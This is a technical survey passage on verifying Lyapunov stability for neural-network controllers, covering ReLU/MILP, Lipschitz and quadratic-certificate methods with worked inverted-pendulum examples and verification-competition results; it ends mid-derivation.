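# Verifying Lyapunov stability of learned discrete-time controllers: ReLU-based, quadratic and Lipschitz-based methods

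## What has to be proved, and where do the assumptions enter?

At each time step, a feedback controller reads the state of a machine, called the plant, and uses it to compute an input. An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if states that start close to it stay close and eventually return to it, as a balanced pole returns upright after a light push. For a linear plant with a linear controller, the eigenvalues of a matrix determine stability. With a neural network controller, eigenvalues determine stability only in a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, whose size is unknown, and a simulation tests only one starting state at a time.

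The standard way to prove stability over a whole region at once is to find a Lyapunov function. Like energy in a system with friction, it is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and always falling. The theory is more than a century old. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) surveys the newer practice of training the function as a neural network, often together with the controller. Training produces only a candidate, so a separate program, the verifier, has to prove that the candidate meets these conditions.

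### The three conditions

In discrete time the closed loop is

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))),

where x is the state, π the controller and f the plant, which gives the next state from the present state and input. Put the equilibrium at x = 0. A continuous function V is a Lyapunov function for this loop on a region R if

1. V(0) = 0;
2. V(x) > 0 for every other x in R;
3. V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) for every x in R except 0.

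Condition 3 is the decrease condition. Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, prove that the three conditions together make the equilibrium asymptotically stable. In outline, V keeps falling along a trajectory but cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit c. If c were positive, the state would stay in a closed shell that excludes the origin. On that shell the drop in V per step is continuous and positive, so it has a smallest value γ > 0. V would then fall by at least γ at every step and eventually drop below c, which contradicts c being the limit.

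Papers differ in how much V has to fall. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) requires V to fall by at least a fixed fraction of its value at each step, which gives exponential convergence. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) requires V to fall by at least a fixed amount outside a small ball around the equilibrium, because inside the ball the drop shrinks towards zero and numerical checks become unreliable.

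The first two conditions can hold by design. For any network g, the function g(x) − g(0) vanishes at 0. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) use V(x) = max(0, g(x) − g(0)) + ε‖x‖₁, where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the state's components and ε is a small positive number. This V is positive away from 0 whatever the weights of g. The decrease condition can't be guaranteed this way because it involves the plant, and most of the verification work goes into it. The size of the set of starting states it protects has to be determined separately, since a single discrete step can take the state out of R.

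### A pendulum in steps of 0.05 seconds

Wu and colleagues and Ledesma Martin and Pauli both test their methods on an inverted pendulum with the same constants: mass m = 0.15 kg, length l = 0.5 m, friction b = 0.1, gravity g = 9.81 m/s², and a motor torque u of at most 6 Nm in either direction. The state is the angle θ from upright and the angular velocity ω, and the physics is

dθ/dt = ω,  dω/dt = (mgl sin θ + u − bω) / (ml²).

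Forward Euler turns this into a one-step map by assuming that the rates stay constant for 0.05 s. With the numbers put in:

θ(t+1) = θ + 0.05 ω
ω(t+1) = 0.981 sin θ + 0.867 ω + 1.333 u

(Ledesma Martin and Pauli write f for the rates; the next state is the current state plus 0.05 times f.) Without control the upright position is unstable: the linearised map has an eigenvalue of about 1.16, so a small lean grows by about 16% per step. Gravity exerts at most mgl = 0.74 Nm, an eighth of the torque the motor can supply. Wu and colleagues start training from the linear controller u = −1.977 θ − 0.976 ω, computed with the linear quadratic regulator, a standard optimal-control method.

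A proof about this map doesn't establish the same result for the real pendulum, because forward Euler ignores how the pendulum's acceleration changes during the 0.05 s step.

### Why the discrete condition is a different problem

A learned controller runs on a digital computer, which reads the sensors, evaluates the network and holds the torque constant until the next reading. Wu and colleagues point out that modern learned controllers take long enough to compute that control is effectively discrete, even if the physical system evolves continuously.

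In continuous time, with dx/dt = F(x, u), the decrease condition is ∇V(x)·F(x, π(x)) < 0. V needs a gradient, so researchers usually build it from smooth units such as tanh. In discrete time V need only be continuous, which, as Dawson and colleagues note, lets researchers use ReLU units despite their kink. The drawback is that the discrete condition composes V with f and f with π, and the verifier has to compare V at two different states. In the continuous condition, the plant's rates appear only once, multiplied by the gradient.

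The two conditions can also disagree. For a quadratic V and an Euler step of length h,

V(x + hF) − V(x) = h ∇V(x)·F + h² V(F),

and the last term is never negative, so the discrete condition is the stricter one. Take V = θ² + ω² for the pendulum under the linear controller above, and start it at rest at θ = 1. The continuous derivative of V there is exactly zero. In the discrete loop the controller brakes hard for a full 0.05 s, the velocity goes from 0 to −1.81, and V rises from 1 to 4.28. The loop is stable near upright all the same; θ² + ω² is simply the wrong function to show it.

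### Why samples do not settle it

Training minimises a loss that adds up violations of the conditions at sampled states. Dawson and colleagues use 10,000 random points for their own continuous-time pendulum and warn that zero loss is only statistical evidence that the conditions hold. Ledesma Martin and Pauli likewise take zero loss to show that the conditions hold at the training samples, and they verify the rest of the region separately.

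A made-up loop with one state variable shows how the loss can be zero on every sample while V increases between samples. Let the next state be x/2 plus a tent-shaped bump that rises from 0 at x = 0.5 to 0.5 at x = 0.55 and falls back to 0 at x = 0.6. Let V(x) = |x|, and take the samples at multiples of 0.1. At each sample the next state is half the present one, so V halves and the loss is zero. At x = 0.55 the next state is 0.775, so V increases from 0.55 to 0.775.

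Denser sampling would catch this tent but still miss a narrower one. The number of points needed also grows quickly with the number of state variables. Wu and colleagues verify their pendulum over the box |θ|, |ω| ≤ 12, where an even grid of 10,000 points, 100 per axis, has a spacing of 0.24. They also test a planar drone with six state variables, for which 100 points per axis would make a trillion points.

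### Lipschitz, ReLU, sound, complete, conservative

A function is Lipschitz continuous on a set if some constant L satisfies ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y in the set. L caps how fast the output can change, and it depends on the set. For example, x² has L = 2 on [−1, 1], L = 20 on [−10, 10], and no finite L on the whole line. The pendulum map has L = 3.18 if one measures distances by the largest component and counts the torque as an input (0.981 + 0.867 + 1.333). A known L can turn samples into proof. In the tent example, the steepest slope is 10.5. If L were at most 2, the sample at 0.5, whose next state is 0.25, would limit the next state from 0.55 to at most 0.25 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.35, which would rule out a rise there.

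A ReLU network is a neural network whose units output max(0, z). It is piecewise affine, meaning that its input space divides into finitely many pieces and the output on each piece is a linear function plus a constant. For example, two units give the absolute value, |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and three give the tent. Every ReLU network is therefore Lipschitz. The sine in the pendulum map is also Lipschitz, but it is not affine on any interval, so no finite ReLU network can equal it on an interval, though one can approximate it closely.

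A verifier is sound if it never accepts a false Lyapunov function, and complete if, given enough time, it accepts every true one. Either property alone is easy to achieve, since a program can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything. A method is conservative if it rejects valid certificates or certifies only part of the region of attraction, the set of states from which the closed loop converges.

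Suppose the next state is x/2, V(x) = |x|, and the verifier works on the interval [0.5, 1]. V halves at every step, so the certificate is valid. A crude but sound verifier bounds V separately at the next state and the present state. The first is at most 0.5 and the second is at least 0.5, so the change in V is at most 0. This does not prove a strict decrease, so the verifier rejects the certificate. Splitting the interval at 0.75 gives tighter bounds. The change is at most 0.375 − 0.5 = −0.125 on the left half and at most 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 on the right half, which proves the decrease. This method is called branch and bound. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) calls a single pass of bounds an incomplete verifier and the version with splitting a complete one. In practice the splitting runs under a time limit, so the paper's tool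 can return verified, falsified or unknown.

Soundness proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how this affected the scoring of verifiers. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated a specification only within a numerical tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and in principle both answers could count as correct. The 2026 rules check a counterexample's input exactly. They still give full points if its output falls short of a violation by up to 0.0001, but such a result can no longer overturn another tool's proof. Lyapunov checks are vulnerable to similar numerical problems near the equilibrium, where the true decrease in the Lyapunov function is tiny.

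SMT solvers search for a state that satisfies a logical formula. Some can report that a violation exists once the constraints are loosened by a small tolerance δ, and *LLM2Cert* (2026) cautions that such results may not settle the exact mathematical claim. It therefore pairs the SMT solver with Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer checks step by step.

### Three places for an assumption

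A verification method can restrict the plant, the controller or the Lyapunov function V. The plant exists independently of the proof, so an assumption about it can be false. The engineer designs the controller, so the network in the proof can be the same one that runs on the machine. V exists only in the proof, so restricting its shape may lead the method to miss a certificate or certify a smaller region, but it cannot make a sound verifier accept a false claim.

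"Tied to ReLU" therefore means different things for different methods. Dai and colleagues use leaky ReLU networks (units that output max(z, cz), with c at least 0 and below 1) in all three places. This makes the whole decrease expression piecewise affine, so an optimiser can maximise it exactly using binary variables for the units. For the pendulum, this means training a network to imitate the map above, then proving that the imitation is stable. Dai and colleagues argue that networks can approximate any smooth system, and that for soft robots or machines in contact with their surroundings, a network fitted to measurements may be easier to get than equations. Wu and colleagues object that real systems are rarely neural networks.

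Whether a stability proof for a learned model of the dynamics also holds for the true system depends on a margin. If the network's prediction of the next state is off by up to e, then V at the true next state can exceed V at the predicted one by up to L·e, where L is the Lipschitz constant of V. The proof carries over wherever the verified decrease in V is larger than L·e. Close to the equilibrium, the decrease goes to zero but the model error may not, so the proof may not carry over there.

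Wu and colleagues use ReLU for the controller and V but not for the plant. The plant model keeps its sine, which the verifier bounds between straight lines on each small cell of the region. Ledesma Martin and Pauli do the same but vary V. A quadratic V restricts the certificate, which is the third kind of restriction. According to Wu and colleagues, Shaoru Chen and colleagues combined a quadratic V with a neural-network model of the plant in 2021, so a method without ReLU in V can still depend on a network model.

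| Family | Plant f | Controller π | Lyapunov function V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mixed-integer check (Dai and colleagues) | Leaky ReLU network | Leaky ReLU network, cut off at the input limits | Leaky ReLU network plus a 1-norm |
| Quadratic certificate | Neural network (Chen and colleagues) or known formula with linear bounds (baseline of Ledesma Martin and Pauli) | ReLU network in the baseline | Quadratic, xᵀPx |
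| Samples plus a Lipschitz constant | Lipschitz, constant known | Lipschitz, constant known | Lipschitz, constant known |
| Mixed-integer check with bounded dynamics (Wu and colleagues) | Lipschitz, with linear bounds on each cell | ReLU network | ReLU network |
| The same with structured V (Ledesma Martin and Pauli) | Known formula, with linear bounds on each cell | ReLU network | ReLU-based network, some variants with quadratic terms |
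| Bound propagation with splitting (Li and colleagues) | Formula built from supported operations | Any network built from supported operations | Any function built from supported operations |
| Sum-of-squares programming | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |

Li and colleagues' tool supports operations including sine, division, tanh and ReLU, so it can handle the pendulum map without changes. Sum-of-squares programming, an older technique that proves a polynomial is non-negative by writing it as a sum of squares, would require replacing the sine with a polynomial.

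### Propose, check, retrain

Most of these methods run the verifier inside a training loop. A learner proposes a controller and a candidate V. The verifier checks the conditions over the whole region and either certifies them or returns a counterexample, a state where one of them fails. The learner adds that state to its training data, retrains and proposes again. Since exact checks are slow, Wu and colleagues first search for violations with gradient steps and call the sound verifier only at the end of a training round. A verifier that relaxes the dynamics can also return a false alarm, a state that violates the relaxed condition but not the true one. Wu and colleagues then split the cell and check again. The loop is not guaranteed to end. If it does, the guarantee depends only on the last check, so the training can be heuristic.

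The pendulum allows one turn of the loop by hand, with the linear controller held fixed. The proposal V = θ² + ω² fails, and the counterexample is θ = 1, ω = 0. A second proposal is V = 10θ² + s², where s = ω + 1.2θ. At the old counterexample it falls from 11.44 to 10.37. For the rest of the box |θ|, |ω| ≤ 1, the torque stays below its limit and sin θ lies between 0.841 and 1 times θ. Putting this into the one-step map gives

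V(next) − V = −(1.164 − k²) θ² + (0.94 + 0.75k) θs − 0.834 s²,

where k depends on θ but always lies between 0.005 and 0.161. For every such k this expression is negative unless θ and s are both zero, so the decrease condition holds on the entire box.

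## How does verification work when the system model is a ReLU network?

Dai and colleagues use leaky ReLU networks for the plant model, the controller and the Lyapunov function V, so that an off-the-shelf optimisation solver can check the decrease condition exactly. As far as they knew, they were the first to train a neural network controller together with a neural network Lyapunov function that certifies it.

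### Three networks, one piecewise affine function

The plant model comes from data. For the pendulum, Dai and colleagues simulate the physical equations from many states and inputs, then fit a network φ_dyn that predicts the next state. Write f̂ for this model, to keep it apart from the true plant f, and u* for the input that holds the equilibrium (for a hovering drone, the thrust that balances its weight). With the equilibrium at x = 0, the three functions are

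f̂(x, u) = φ_dyn(x, u) − φ_dyn(0, u*)
π(x) = clamp(φ_π(x) − φ_π(0) + u*)
V(x) = φ_V(x) − φ_V(0) + ‖Rx‖₁

Subtracting each network's value at the equilibrium ensures that, at 0, the model stays put under the input u*, the controller outputs u*, and V is 0. Without the subtraction, a small fitting error would move the model's equilibrium away from 0, and no V could meet the conditions.

The clamp keeps the controller's output within the input limits and is equivalent to two ReLU units in a row. For the pendulum's limit of 6 Nm in either direction, clamp(z) = 6 − max(0, 12 − max(0, z + 6)). This gives 6 for z = 10, 0 for z = 0 and −6 for z = −10.

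The last term of V, ‖Rx‖₁, helps keep V positive around the equilibrium. The point 0 most likely lies inside one affine piece of φ_V, so φ_V(x) − φ_V(0) is linear near 0, and if it is positive on one side of 0, it is negative on the other. The 1-norm rises in every direction from 0, so a large enough R makes V positive on both sides. In one dimension, if φ_V has slope 0.3 at 0 and R = 0.5, V rises by 0.8 per unit to the right and by 0.2 per unit to the left. With R = 0.2, V would still be negative on the left. Training adjusts the matrix R along with the weights, in a form that keeps its columns linearly independent, so that ‖Rx‖₁ is zero only at x = 0. Farther out, φ_V can still make V negative, so the verifier has to check that V is positive as well as that it decreases. The V of Ledesma Martin and Pauli is positive whatever its weights, so it doesn't need the positivity check.

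Compositions and differences of piecewise affine functions are piecewise affine, so the next state f̂(x, π(x)), the value of V there and the change in V are all piecewise affine in x. In principle, one could list the pieces and check the corners of each. But each unit can be on either side of its kink, so n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations.

### One unit as linear constraints

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) avoids the list by giving each unit a binary variable β that records which side of the kink it is on. Let a unit compute w = max(y, cy), and suppose y is known to lie between a negative number lo and a positive number up. Four inequalities describe the unit:

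w ≥ y
w ≥ cy
w ≤ cy + (1 − c)·up·β
w ≤ y − (1 − c)·lo·(1 − β)

For example, suppose c = 0.1 and the unit computes y = 1.5θ + ω + 0.5 from the pendulum's state. On the box |θ|, |ω| ≤ 1, y lies between −2 and 3, so the last two inequalities become w ≤ 0.1y + 2.7β and w ≤ y + 1.8(1 − β).

At y = 2, β = 1 gives w ≥ 2 and w ≤ 2, so w = 2. β = 0 is impossible because it would require w ≤ 0.2 and w ≥ 2. At y = −1, β = 0 gives w = −0.1, and β = 1 is impossible because it would require w ≤ −1 and w ≥ −0.1. So the inequalities allow only the unit's true output. Engineers call this the big-M encoding, after the constants (here 2.7 and 1.8), which must be large enough to switch off an inequality when it should not apply.

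The solver starts by letting every β take any value between 0 and 1. This makes the problem a linear programme, which is quick to solve but allows outputs the network cannot produce. For example, at y = 0 the true output is 0, but β = 0.4 allows w to reach 1.08. Because the relaxation only adds possible values, its maximum is an upper bound on the true maximum. The solver then fixes one β at 0 in one branch and at 1 in another, solves both, and discards any branch whose upper bound is no higher than the best true value found so far. It also adds linear constraints, called cuts, to tighten the relaxation.

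Verification time depends on the range computed for each y, because a wider range loosens the relaxation. If the range in the example were −20 to 30 instead of −2 to 3, the relaxed output at y = 0 could reach 12. The fastest way to compute ranges is interval arithmetic, which passes an interval through the network layer by layer. Solving a small linear or mixed-integer programme for each unit takes longer but gives tighter ranges. A unit whose range lies entirely on one side of zero needs no binary variable.

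### Two maximisation problems

With every unit encoded in this way, Dai and colleagues maximise two expressions over a box around the equilibrium:

1. ε₁‖Rx‖₁ − V(x)
2. V(f̂(x, π(x))) − V(x) + ε₂V(x)

The first expression measures how far V falls short of being positive. Solvers handle ≥ but not >, so the condition V(x) > 0 becomes V(x) ≥ ε₁‖Rx‖₁, with ε₁ between 0 and 1. The stricter condition excludes nothing important, because any positive piecewise affine V satisfies it after being multiplied by a large enough constant. The second expression measures how far V falls short of decreasing by the fraction ε₂ in one step.

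Both expressions equal 0 at x = 0, so neither maximum can be negative. If both maxima are 0, the Lyapunov conditions hold on the whole box. If either is positive, the state that attains it is the worst counterexample in the box for that condition. The solver usually finds other counterexamples before it reaches the maximum, and training can use those too.

The encoding neither adds nor removes any behaviour of the networks, so the method is sound and complete for the model, and any counterexample it finds is a real violation by the model. In practice, numerical tolerance weakens the guarantee. Dai and colleagues treat a maximum of about 10⁻⁶ as zero, so V is certain to fall only where V(x) > 10⁻⁶/ε₂. If ε₂ were 0.01, the guarantee would not cover states with V below 0.0001.

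### Training against the solver

Dai and colleagues use the counterexamples in two ways. The first is the loop of proposing, checking and retraining on a growing set of counterexamples. The second treats the solver's maximum as the training loss. After each solve, they fix the binary variables at their optimal values and keep only the constraints that hold with equality. This leaves a system of linear equations, so the maximum becomes an explicit formula in the network weights. They differentiate this formula and adjust the weights to lower the maximum. This min-max training needs no training set, but it calls the solver for every gradient step.

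The table gives average times for both, measured on relatively small boxes. The counts of binary variables follow from the network sizes, with one variable for each hidden unit, one for each component of Rx (taking R as square) and two for each clamped input. The variables for V are counted twice because the decrease condition evaluates V at two states.

| Task | State variables | Hidden units in model, controller, V | Binary variables, at most | Counterexample training | Min-max training |
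|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 10, 4, 16 | 52 | 8.4 s | 224 s |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 14, 10, 24 | 88 | 948 s | 1,005 s |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | 20, 24, 36 | 148 | No result after 5 days | 65.7 hours |

The figure for counterexample training on the 2D quadrotor excludes two of its ten runs, which timed out after six hours. On the 3D quadrotor, Dai and colleagues made only three runs, and they call the comparison inconclusive. They suspect that with twelve state variables, the counterexamples are too few to represent the space, so the networks fit the counterexamples but violate the conditions elsewhere.

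These networks are tiny by machine learning standards. In the worst case, solving time grows exponentially with the number of binary variables, which Dai and colleagues call the main obstacle to larger systems. Branching and cutting make solving much faster than the worst case, as the results for 148 variables show.

### What the experiments found

For their main pendulum result, Dai and colleagues began with a box covering angles within 0.2π of upright and angular velocities up to 1, where training took a few minutes. They then enlarged the box in stages, initializing each stage with the networks from the previous one. The final box covers every angle and angular velocities up to 5, and both training methods converged on it within 3 hours. They take the region of attraction to be the largest sublevel set of V that fits inside the box. This rule has a gap, because a discrete step can jump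 across the box's edge. The resulting region was small. In simulations with the original physical equations, the pendulum also returned to upright from many states outside the region, including some outside the box.

The 2D quadrotor took about a day. Its box allows positions up to 0.75 from the hovering point, tilts up to 90 degrees, speeds up to 4 and rotation rates up to 2.75. Dai and colleagues then simulated 10,000 random starts with the physical equations. The network controller reached hover from 9,996 of them, including all 8,078 from which a linear quadratic regulator did.

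This test compares controllers and provides little evidence about the certificate. The initial states come from a somewhat larger box, about half of which lies outside the verified one. Part of the network's advantage also comes from the input limits, which its training takes into account, whereas the regulator often commands more thrust than the rotors can give. With higher limits, the regulator stabilised many of the initial states from which it had failed before.

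For the 3D quadrotor, training took 3 days, and the drone reached hover in the simulations shown. V always fell along trajectories of the network model, but it sometimes rose along trajectories of the physical equations. The model's mean squared error was about 10⁻⁴, compared with about 10⁻⁶ for the pendulum and the 2D quadrotor. A more accurate network would have been too large for the solver. Dai and colleagues liken this to linear control, where the regulator's quadratic Lyapunov function can also rise under the true nonlinear dynamics. The comparison is fair, but the stability proof covers only the network model, and the only evidence of stability under the drone's physical equations comes from simulations.

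### A better-shaped V

Wang, Andersson and Tron (2024), in *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search*, keep the leaky ReLU plant model and the MILP check but restrict the shape of V. Each unit of their network has a direction in state space and computes a piecewise linear function that never decreases in that direction. The directions point all around the equilibrium. In two dimensions, (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) are enough. When the state moves away from 0 in any direction, at least one unit's output rises and none falls, so V rises along every ray from the equilibrium. V is therefore positive by construction, and the solver only has to handle the decrease problem.

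The shape also helps find a larger region of attraction. The sublevel sets of such a V are nested and have no holes or disconnected parts. Wang and colleagues place a square inside the current sublevel set, compute its largest possible size with another MILP, and change the weights to make the square bigger. They then retrain until the decrease condition holds on the enlarged set, and repeat. On four simulated systems with two to four state variables, including a pendulum and a cart with a pole, they report larger regions than earlier methods and about half the training time of Dai and colleagues' method. They attribute the speedup to the smaller space of functions to search. Their guarantee is still for a piecewise linear plant, so the same question about model error remains for most physical systems.

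### From the model to the real plant

A model error of at most e can raise V at the next state by at most Le, where L is the Lipschitz constant of V. With the fractional decrease that Dai and colleagues require, this margin gives an explicit guarantee. The model satisfies V(f̂(x, π(x))) ≤ (1 − ε₂)V(x), so the true next state satisfies

V(f(x, π(x))) ≤ (1 − ε₂)V(x) + Le.

The right-hand side is below V(x) exactly when V(x) > Le/ε₂. Outside the sublevel set V ≤ Le/ε₂, V is therefore sure to fall. From a state inside this set, the next value of V is at most (1 − ε₂)Le/ε₂ + Le, which equals Le/ε₂, so the state can't leave again. Applying the inequality t times gives

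V(x(t)) ≤ (1 − ε₂)ᵗ V(x(0)) + Le/ε₂,

as long as the trajectory stays in the region where the bounds hold. The state approaches the small sublevel set, but the proof doesn't establish convergence to the equilibrium itself. Since V(x) ≥ ε₁‖Rx‖₁, the set fits inside a ball of radius Le/(ε₁ε₂σ), where σ is the smallest singular value of R. A slow decrease makes the ball large, because dividing by ε₂ = 0.01 multiplies the model error by a hundred.

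The pendulum's one-step map has a single nonlinear term, 0.981 sin θ, so one can build a ReLU model of it by hand, joining the points of the sine curve at multiples of π/8 with straight lines. Between −π and π this takes 16 pieces, or 15 ReLU units and a linear term. A straight line across an interval of width h misses the sine by at most h²/8, which here is 0.0193. The model then predicts the next angle exactly and the next angular velocity to within e = 0.981 × 0.0193 = 0.019. If V has Lipschitz constant 1 and falls by at least 10% per step on this model, then on the true map it falls wherever it exceeds 0.19. If it fell by only 1% per step on the model, the threshold would be 1.9. Halving the spacing would cut e to a quarter but require about twice as many ReLU units, each with its own binary variable.

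The uncertain ball comes from using one constant e for the whole region. The hand-built model is exact at θ = 0, and its error is at most 0.05|θ| at every angle. If V(x) is at least |θ|, the error can raise V by at most 5% of its value. A 10% decrease in V under the model then guarantees at least a 5% decrease under the true map, however close the state is to the equilibrium. An error bound that shrinks in proportion to the distance from the equilibrium can therefore preserve the full stability result. Fitting a network to samples does not give such a bound, even when the formula for f̂ forces the model to be exact at the equilibrium.

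### Average error is not a bound

The mean squared error of 10⁻⁴ for the 3D quadrotor can't be used as e, because a model that is exact on 9,999 samples out of 10,000 and off by 1 on the last has the same mean squared error. Even the largest error among the samples doesn't bound the error between them.

Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, close this gap with Lipschitz continuity. They work in continuous time, where a network φ learns the rates of change of an unknown plant. Let α be the largest error at any sample, δ the greatest distance from any point of the region to its nearest sample, and K_f and K_φ the Lipschitz constants of the plant and the network. Between a point and its nearest sample, the plant's rates change by at most K_f δ and the network's by at most K_φ δ. The error anywhere is therefore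 at most

K_f δ + α + K_φ δ.

If the gradient of V has norm at most M, the error can change the rate at which V falls by at most M times this sum. Zhou and colleagues choose a margin β larger than that product (this β is unrelated to the binary variables) and require V to fall faster than β along the learned model, so that V also falls along the true plant. An SMT solver checks the condition. Because a smaller M allows a smaller margin, the training loss also penalises large gradients of V.

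A fixed margin can't hold near the equilibrium, because V has its minimum there and so its gradient and rate of change go to zero. The solver therefore leaves a small ball around the origin out of its check, and the theory uses a weaker notion of stability, in which trajectories converge to a set instead of a point. In experiments on three systems, including an inverted pendulum, Zhou and colleagues still found regions of attraction comparable to those computed with the true dynamics.

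The method needs K_f, a property of the plant that data alone can't establish. Zhou and colleagues assume it is known. The method can also need many samples. For the pendulum's one-step map, K_f is 3.18. If the network has the same constant and fits every sample perfectly, δ must be at most 0.0016 to guarantee an error of at most 0.01. Covering all angles, angular velocities up to 5 and torques up to 6 Nm that densely takes about 24 billion samples.

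The hand-built model reached nearly the same accuracy with 15 units and no samples, but building it required the formula for the dynamics. Without a formula, the error bound must rely on an assumption such as a known K_f. Shaoru Chen and colleagues, who pair a network model with a quadratic V, also use an explicit bound on the model error.

### ReLU dynamics as a competition benchmark

Verification of ReLU plant models has since become a standard test for general-purpose tools. The LSNC-ReLU benchmark, from the team behind the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN, contains a controller and a Lyapunov function trained for the 2D quadrotor. A shallow ReLU network replaces the quadrotor's equations, so tools that support ReLU but not sines can run the benchmark. The combined network has 6 inputs and only 275 parameters. Each of the 80 problems covers a random ring of states with c₁ < V(x) < c₂. When c₁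 is positive, the ring excludes the neighbourhood of the equilibrium, where verification is difficult.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists a result for only one tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, which proved the property on 68 rings and found counterexamples on the other 12. That year its developers had added a technique that, during branch and bound, discards the parts of a region that are already settled. They report that it cut the running time for verifying neural Lyapunov functions by more than half.

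In 2026 the organisers moved the benchmark from the competition's extended track to its regular track, which contains the problems that at least half of the teams vote for. The time limits of the 80 problems add up to 0.6 hours, or 27 seconds each on average. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

| Tool | Rings proved | Counterexamples found | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 68 | 12 | 0 |
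| Vibecheck | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Agate | 0 | 0 | 8 |

A separate team at Stony Brook University developed Vibecheck, so the benchmark looks less tailored to its authors' own tool. The team built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. Several other tools that entered every regular benchmark, such as NeuralSAT, don't appear in the results; the organisers leave out tools that time out on every problem.

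NNV and PyRAT found most of the counterexamples but proved nothing. A single state that violates a property is enough to refute it, but a proof has to cover the whole six-dimensional ring. This is hard even with only 275 parameters. By contrast, on a benchmark of malware classifiers with at least 102,000 parameters each, the same two tools proved 119 and 118 of the 121 properties that alpha-beta-CROWN proved.

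The two tools that solved everything use other methods besides MILP. Alpha-beta-CROWN computes bounds on a graphics processor and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose, and it uses MILP for some smaller networks. Vibecheck combines similar bounds with MILP and other techniques. The two tools' times can't be compared directly with the day that Dai and colleagues needed for their 2D quadrotor, because that day included training and many calls to the solver. Like Dai and colleagues' certificates, the 68 proofs hold for the ReLU model of the quadrotor. The benchmark's description gives no bound on how much that model differs from the quadrotor's equations.

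## What does a quadratic Lyapunov function make easier, and what does it cost?

A quadratic Lyapunov function has the form V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix. For the pendulum it is

V = pθ² + 2qθω + rω²,

so three numbers define the whole certificate. With n state variables P has n(n + 1)/2 free entries, which makes 21 for a planar drone with six state variables and 78 for a 3D quadrotor with twelve.

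Whether V is positive away from 0 depends only on P. It is positive there exactly when every eigenvalue of P is positive, which for the pendulum means p > 0 and pr > q². The function that passed the check by hand, 10θ² + (ω + 1.2θ)², has p = 11.44, q = 1.2 and r = 1, so pr − q² = 10 and both conditions hold.

At any fixed state, the decrease condition is linear in P. In the earlier counterexample, where the pendulum goes from rest at θ = 1 to ω = −1.81, V changes by −3.62q + 3.28r, so it decreases exactly when q > 0.905r. The function θ² + ω² fails this test because it has q = 0 and r = 1. The same counterexample rules out every other matrix with q ≤ 0.905r, without testing each one. The matrices that satisfy the condition at every state form a convex set, because the average of two valid matrices is also valid. The valid weights of a neural V need not form a convex set, because the decrease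 condition is generally not linear in them.

The sublevel sets of a quadratic Lyapunov function V are ellipsoids centred on the equilibrium. If the ellipsoid V ≤ c lies inside the box where V has been verified to decrease, every trajectory that starts in the ellipsoid stays there, because V falls at every step and the ellipsoid contains every state in the whole state space with V ≤ c.

A stable linear loop x(t+1) = Ax always has a quadratic Lyapunov function, and solving the linear equation AᵀPA − P = −I gives one. A nonlinear loop with a stable linearisation therefore has a quadratic Lyapunov function on some neighbourhood of the equilibrium. The drawbacks of using only quadratic functions appear farther from the equilibrium.

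### What an ellipse leaves out

When two variables are each cubed at every step, the region of attraction of 0 is the open square |x₁|, |x₂| < 1. V = x₁² + x₂² decreases at each step from every point in the square except 0, but its largest sublevel set there is the unit disc, which covers 79% of the square's area. No other ellipse inside the square covers more. In six dimensions, the unit ball covers 8% of the corresponding cube, and in twelve it covers 0.03%.

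An off-centre equilibrium makes the loss worse. If the first variable instead becomes x₁ + 0.2x₁(x₁ + 1)(x₁ − 3), the region of attraction is the rectangle −1 < x₁ < 3, |x₂| < 1, which has twice the area of the square. Every sublevel set of a quadratic V is symmetric about 0, so the ellipse must stay inside the original square and covers at most 39% of the rectangle.

For the pendulum, the decrease condition holds on the whole box |θ|, |ω| ≤ 1 with the P above. The largest ellipse defined by this P that fits inside the box reaches ω = ±1 but only θ = ±0.30, and it covers 22% of the box. A different P might give an ellipse that covers more of the box, but it would also have to satisfy the decrease condition.

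### Sectors and semidefinite programming

If the plant is linear, x(t+1) = Ax + Bu, V at the next state is quadratic in x and u together. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) uses this to write the decrease condition as a single quadratic inequality in the state and the network's output. Verification then also requires quadratic inequalities that describe the network.

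Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, do this unit by unit. Suppose a unit computes w = φ(v). The unit lies in the sector [α, β] if its graph runs between the lines αv and βv, or equivalently if

(w − αv)(βv − w) ≥ 0.

ReLU and tanh both lie in the sector [0, 1]. On a bounded interval, tanh has a narrower sector, which for |v| ≤ 2 is [0.482, 1] because tanh(2)/2 = 0.482. The method also works for sigmoid, leaky ReLU and any other unit whose sector slopes can be computed. If the unit's input at equilibrium isn't zero, Yin and colleagues draw the sector's two bounding lines through the equilibrium point on the graph rather than the origin.

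Stack the outputs of all units into a vector w and measure everything from its equilibrium value. The matrix inequality, with semicolons separating rows, is

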